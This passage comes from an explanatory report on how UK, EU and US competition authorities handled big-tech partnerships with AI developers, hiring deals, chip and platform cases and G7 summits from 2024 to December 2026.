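Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. A firm has material influence over another when it can materially affect how the other runs its business and pursues its commercial goals. This influence can come from votes, board seats or a loan that the other firm depends on. In a May 2024 case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, the CMA had explained that it could also come from a contract for computing power, if the developer came to depend on the supplier. The CMA found that the Mistral partnership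 did not qualify for review either.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by March 2024, through loans that could convert into non-voting shares. It had also become Anthropic's main cloud provider for certain work and had the right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that such terms could contribute to material influence. But the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two firms did not reach a 25% share on any measure it tried.

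Alphabet, Google's parent, had a similar relationship with Anthropic, and here the CMA did rule on influence. Alphabet held only non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA also gave weight to the non-exclusive contracts for computing power and distribution. Anthropic could buy from both Google and Amazon, which supports Barnett's argument that developers avoid dependence by working with several platforms.

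The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) page dates the call for comments to 30 July 2024, a week after the joint statement, but the CMA had been looking into the partnership before either. It had learned about Google's consultation rights in April, through the Amazon case, and had written to Google with questions on 13 June.

OpenAI was more dependent on its partner, Microsoft, which had invested nearly $14 billion since 2019. Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* quotes the CMA as finding a "high level of material influence". But the CMA considered that Microsoft had acquired this in 2019, so the influence did not make the partnership reviewable. The CMA found that Microsoft had not since gained de facto control, which would have counted as a new merger. De facto control would have meant that Microsoft could in practice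 determine OpenAI's commercial policy, even without a majority of votes.

Microsoft had also given up some of its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing power while the CMA was studying the partnership, though it kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA thought this reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that the authority asked for comments in December 2023, did not open the formal inquiry until 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day.

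The CMA applied the Enterprise Act 2002 and its existing guidance to three of the most important deals in the industry and found that all three fell outside them. It stopped at that legal threshold each time and did not assess the effects on competition, so the decisions do not show that the partnerships were harmless. In the OpenAI case, the CMA said its finding did not mean "that no competition concerns arise", as National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reported.

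### The Commission and the Illumina judgment

The European Commission also thought that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because it believed Microsoft had obtained all the assets it needed to take over Inflection's market position. Inflection's turnover was too low for EU merger rules to apply automatically, so the Commission relied on requests from several member states to review the deal.

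EU law lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission. Since 2021 the Commission had encouraged referrals even from countries that could not review the deal under their own laws, so that it could examine large firms' purchases of promising start-ups with little revenue. It had used this approach against Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company that bought the cancer-test developer Grail. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept such referrals.

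The member states then withdrew their requests on Inflection, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would not take a decision. It had agreed with the CMA that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but it never assessed whether this deal harmed competition. Sixteen days later it joined the other G7 members in warning about hiring deals that avoid merger review.

The Commission had already decided in June 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The Commission could still examine the contracts under its ordinary competition rules, for example if an exclusive deal shut out other cloud companies.

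The Commission set out its wider thinking in September 2024 in a policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, which drew on responses to its January call for contributions. The brief described a fast-moving market that new firms were still entering, but where access to data, chips, cloud computing and skilled staff could become a barrier. It also discussed bundling, exclusive contracts and partnerships as possible problems. The Commission concluded that it should keep monitoring the market and use its existing powers, including the Digital Markets Act where a gatekeeper builds AI into a service the Act covers. This was close to what it had promised in the joint statement, but the brief explained more about how it might use those powers.

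### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC (2025) published its staff report on AI partnerships on 17 January 2025, a year after ordering the companies to provide information. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic, none of which qualified for review in the UK. The FTC's staff could concentrate on the terms of the contracts because they did not have to prove that anyone had gained control.

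Microsoft and Amazon alone had committed more than $20 billion. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion, and Amazon had promised Anthropic another $4 billion in November 2024, which brought Amazon's total to $8 billion.

In return, the cloud companies received rights to equity or a share of revenue. They also got, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control over the developer's decisions, and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. For example, if a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $600 million of it on that company's computers, most of the money returns to the investor as revenue. The developer still gets computing power it needs, but rival cloud companies have less chance to win its business.

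The staff raised three concerns. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain. They could also make it more expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud provider, because of the contracts and because engineers had adapted their models to one company's systems. And they could give the investors sensitive technical and business information that competitors did not have. A cloud company that develops its own models might learn what its partner plans to release, or how much computing power the partner needs.

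This is the most direct evidence for the joint statement's third risk, because it shows that the contracts gave investors the means to influence a developer. It does not show that the investors used those means to harm competition, and the staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The study began before the joint statement, so its findings support the authorities' concerns but did not result from the statement.

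Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, agreed with part of the report and dissented from part. He warned that rushing to regulate AI could stifle the technology or drive its development abroad. But he wanted the FTC to stop large technology firms from controlling AI developers in order to protect themselves from competition. He became the agency's chairman three days later.

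## Separate policies and later G7 summits, 2025 to December 2026

Three of the four officials who signed the joint statement had left their posts by the end of January 2025. Margrethe Vestager's term at the European Commission ended a few weeks before Jonathan Kanter left the Antitrust Division in December 2024, and Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as head of the FTC in January. Teresa Ribera took over Vestager's competition portfolio and still held it in December 2026. Sarah Cardell, the fourth signatory, was still chief executive of the CMA when it closed its OpenAI case in March 2025.

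Gail Slater took charge of the Antitrust Division in March 2025 and announced her departure on 12 February 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) mentions reports of friction between the Division and the rest of the administration over particular cases. In April 2026 the White House was considering Michael Murray for the post, according to PYMNTS. Ferguson was still chairman of the FTC in September.

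### American policy under Ferguson

Ferguson told other competition authorities in Edinburgh on 7 May 2025 that they should bring cases after harm occurs instead of writing rules in advance (Ferguson 2025, *Competition in the 21st Century*). He borrowed Slater's comparison of enforcement to a scalpel and regulation to a sledgehammer. He said an authority should identify specific conduct, gather evidence that it hurts consumers or workers, and fit the remedy to the injury. He accepted that this approach would miss some problems.

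Ferguson mainly criticized the EU's Digital Markets Act, objecting to its rigid criteria for choosing gatekeepers and to fines based on a company's worldwide turnover. He also pointed out that five of the seven gatekeepers were American and only one had started in Europe, which he took as evidence that regulation stops European firms from growing. But the gatekeepers became large long before the Act applied to them, so the count is weak evidence of the Act's effects. He conceded that Europe's economic lag had many causes.

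He hoped that AI would be "the first real competitive challenge to Big Tech incumbents in decades", and feared that hasty rules would protect those incumbents. The 2024 signatories had much the same hope, but they were more afraid that the incumbents would shut out challengers before anyone intervened.

Four months later, in Seoul, he came closer to their position. Ferguson (2025), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, said that the markets for chips, data centres and power generation must stay competitive, and that no firm should use dominance in an AI input to slow innovation. He also wanted authorities to watch for incumbents suppressing newcomers. These concerns match the first two risks in the joint statement. He still disagreed about timing, arguing that an authority that intervenes early in a fast-changing market may find that the market has moved on, or may stop it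 from changing.

The FTC's case against Meta supports both views of timing. The case, over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, went to trial more than five years after the agency opened its investigation. In November 2025 the judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in personal social networking once TikTok and YouTube were counted as competitors, and the FTC has appealed. Ferguson could cite the ruling as an example of how a market can change before a case is decided. Khan could reply that the FTC was trying to undo purchases more than a decade old.

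In Seoul, Ferguson also put a condition on international cooperation, which the joint statement had not made dependent on changes to anyone's laws. He complained about foreign laws that seemed to single out American firms, and about investigators who did not respect the confidentiality of legal advice. He said the FTC's ability to work with other authorities "will be affected by the mistreatment of U.S. firms abroad".

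Abbott had urged both American agencies to disavow the joint statement, but neither seems to have done so. The Justice Department (2024) still has its press release online, under a general notice for old material that the page is archived and may be outdated. The notice does not mention any change of policy. Ferguson's speeches are a better guide to American policy.

### Ottawa, October 2025

The G7 authorities met in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025, four weeks after the Seoul speech. The Competition Bureau's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the EU, but none from the United States. The hosts gave no reason for the absence. Ferguson's remarks about cooperation make a boycott conceivable, but no evidence links them to the absence. The Competition Bureau still counted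 the DOJ among the group's members, so the United States had not left.

The main subject was algorithmic pricing, the use of pricing software, which the four authorities had warned about in 2024. Delegates discussed their recent cases, how to detect the practice and whether competition policy needed to change. The OECD wrote a note on the subject for the meeting, and the authorities updated their compendium of what each was doing about digital markets.

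### AI assistants and search

The European Commission has used its strongest powers in a case about WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the software connection that businesses use to reach people on the app. The Commission opened an investigation in December. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. In February the Commission sent Meta formal objections. Meta let its rivals back in March for a fee, but the Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

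On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission had imposed interim measures under a 2003 regulation only once before. It reasoned that in a fast-moving market, competition can disappear long before a final decision. Goodwin reports that Meta called the order regulatory overreach and planned to appeal.

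This case closely matches the joint statement's second risk, because Meta closed its dominant messaging service to products that competed with its own new assistant. The Commission also acted early, as the four authorities had said they wanted to, though it used a power it had held for two decades. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, its early action may have made Meta carry rivals' assistants without payment for up to three years.

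The Commission has also defined interoperability more precisely, at least for Google. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, and in April it published draft measures. Google would have to give rival assistants equally effective access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. It would also have to share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbot providers, on fair terms. The Commission's deadline for final decisions was 27 July 2026.

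The Commission reviewed the Act in April 2026 and concluded that it did not need revision, but left open whether to list generative AI as a separate category later.

A US court has also ordered Google to share data, in the kind of antitrust lawsuit that Ferguson prefers. The DOJ sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive deals that make Google the default search engine and ordered it to share data with qualified rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed, and Goodwin did not expect a hearing before late 2026. The order has a firmer basis because the DOJ had to prove that Google broke the law, but it came five years after the lawsuit. The Commission gave itself about six months for its proceedings because the Act's duties apply without such proof.

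The UK now has a similar shortcut. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in search. The designation covers AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search), but not the Gemini assistant.

### Publishers and their content

AI Overviews also raise the joint statement's concern about monopsony power. Google writes the summaries using publishers' pages, and a reader who gets an answer from a summary may never visit those pages. A newspaper could try to withhold its articles, but it may depend on Google Search for readers.

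In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses publishers' and video makers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, including whether it imposes unfair terms on them. The investigation was still open in mid-2026. The CMA proposed in January 2026 that Google should let publishers keep their content out of these features while staying in its search results. Being able to refuse more safely would give a newspaper some bargaining power, but the proposal wouldn't create another buyer for its content or set a price.

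### Chips and the routes to open models

The EU's most important pending court case on AI mergers concerns Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Run:ai's turnover was too low for automatic review in the EU. The Illumina judgment had stopped the Commission from accepting referrals from countries that could not review a deal themselves. Italy could review this one because its law lets it call in some small deals, and it referred the purchase to the Commission. Nvidia argues that the Commission should not have accepted the referral. The court held a hearing in March 2026, and its ruling is due on 16 December.

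In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share and download open models. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies in a deal each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. If the court backs the Commission in the Run:ai case, a national authority with suitable powers could also refer this much larger deal to the Commission.

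*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the DOJ is already making inquiries. Nvidia could gain control of an important distribution channel for open models, then tie it to its chips, which rely on its own software, CUDA. For example, it might have Hugging Face release each new model for Nvidia chips several weeks before releasing it for other chips. Developers could still choose models freely, but they would have less reason to buy a competitor's hardware.

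In connection with its Hugging Face deal, Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and cloud services. European regulators are examining the pledge, and ten civil society organisations have asked for a full investigation. Even free models need hardware and a way to reach users, and the organisations fear that Europe could escape dependence on the companies that make models only to become dependent on Nvidia.

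The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to other chipmakers. Arm now also sells its own data-centre chips, which gives it a motive to offer its licensees worse terms. Neither American inquiry has produced a public finding of wrongdoing. But both concern the inputs and routes to customers that worried the authorities in 2024, so Ferguson's call for caution has not stopped the agencies from investigating. Slater has kept raising such concerns since she left the DOJ. Bologa quotes her concern that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or better access to computing power.

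### Hiring deals and mergers

American authorities have done less about deals in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal of this kind with Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running trained models, and did not have to file for merger review. US law requires firms to notify the authorities when they acquire voting securities, assets or certain interests in a business that has no shares. Goodwin explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers may not count as any of these, but that the question is unsettled. The CMA, by contrast, had already treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger.

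Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether firms had structured such deals to avoid notification. He partly blamed the previous administration, saying its hostility to acquisitions had encouraged companies to find other ways to combine. This is plausible for the 2024 deals, but it explains Nvidia's Groq deal less well, because Ferguson had been in charge for almost a year by then. In February 2026 a group of senators asked both agencies to investigate. By July neither had brought a case against a deal of this type.

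The Commission may soon change how it assesses deals it has the power to review. In its draft merger guidelines of April 2026, it recognises that a minority stake can harm competition even if it does not give the buyer control, which was one of the worries behind the joint statement's third risk. The guidelines would also create an "innovation shield", under which the Commission would normally have no concerns about purchases of small, research-driven companies. The shield would not protect a buyer that is the largest firm in the relevant market or a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

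Authorities can also reach different decisions on the same merger, as they did with Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest suppliers of stock photographs. The DOJ cleared the merger without conditions, which Goodwin attributes partly to AI image generators becoming serious competitors. In May 2026 the CMA cleared it only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business went to another owner. The decisions can largely be reconciled because AI tools can supply generic images, such as a picture of an office, but not news photographs of real events.

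### AI agents and consumer law

Meta's launch of Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026 tested the joint statement's passage on consumers. Muse is a personal AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks for its user as well as answer questions. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that people must know an agent's risks and limits before they sign up, and must be able to control what it can access and do without asking them. It also said that the terms must contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

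The CMA had been talking to Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. Talks were continuing at the launch, and the CMA said it would act if it had concerns. The CMA was enforcing consumer protection law and did not accuse Meta of harming competition. Its demands resemble transparency and accountability, the two CMA principles that the joint statement had mostly left out. They have more force here because existing consumer law supports them.

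### May rivals cooperate on safety?

The joint statement did not discuss whether AI developers may cooperate to make their products safer. Two developers might each be willing to spend three more months testing a new model if the other did the same, but unwilling to wait alone because their customers might leave. Agreeing to wait would solve the problem, but agreements between rivals to hold back products generally risk breaking competition law. Sharing a testing method is less risky because each developer still decides for itself when to release.

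Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 Ferguson doubted companies' sincerity because they were asking for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. This fits his argument in Edinburgh that large firms often promote rules that burden their rivals.

But a company that sincerely feared its own technology could make both requests. A law would bind every developer, including those unwilling to sign an agreement, while an exemption would let the willing ones start sooner. A broad exemption could also let the leading developers slow down a smaller competitor or save themselves the expense of competing. That risk would depend largely on which limits the exemption covered and who checked them.

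Another senior American official was more open, saying that authorities needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The FTC and DOJ had already started a public inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which would update guidance from 2000. The new guidance could clarify for developers what they may do together.

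The EU's antitrust chief raised the need to regulate AI companies and argued that competition reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition could reduce risk by making society less dependent on one developer's judgement. But it can also push developers to release models before they finish testing them, and a safety agreement would try to relieve that pressure.

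### Paris, December 2026

The G7 authorities met again on 4 December 2026 in Paris. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the authority hosted the summit with the competition and consumer directorate of the French economy ministry. The notice does not list the delegations or mention a communiqué, so it does not show whether the United States, which was absent from Ottawa, attended.

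The summit's subject was almost the same as the joint statement's first risk, "concentrated control of key inputs". Ferguson had named several of the same inputs in Seoul, so the American and European authorities largely agree on which markets to watch. They disagree more about whether to set conduct rules in advance.
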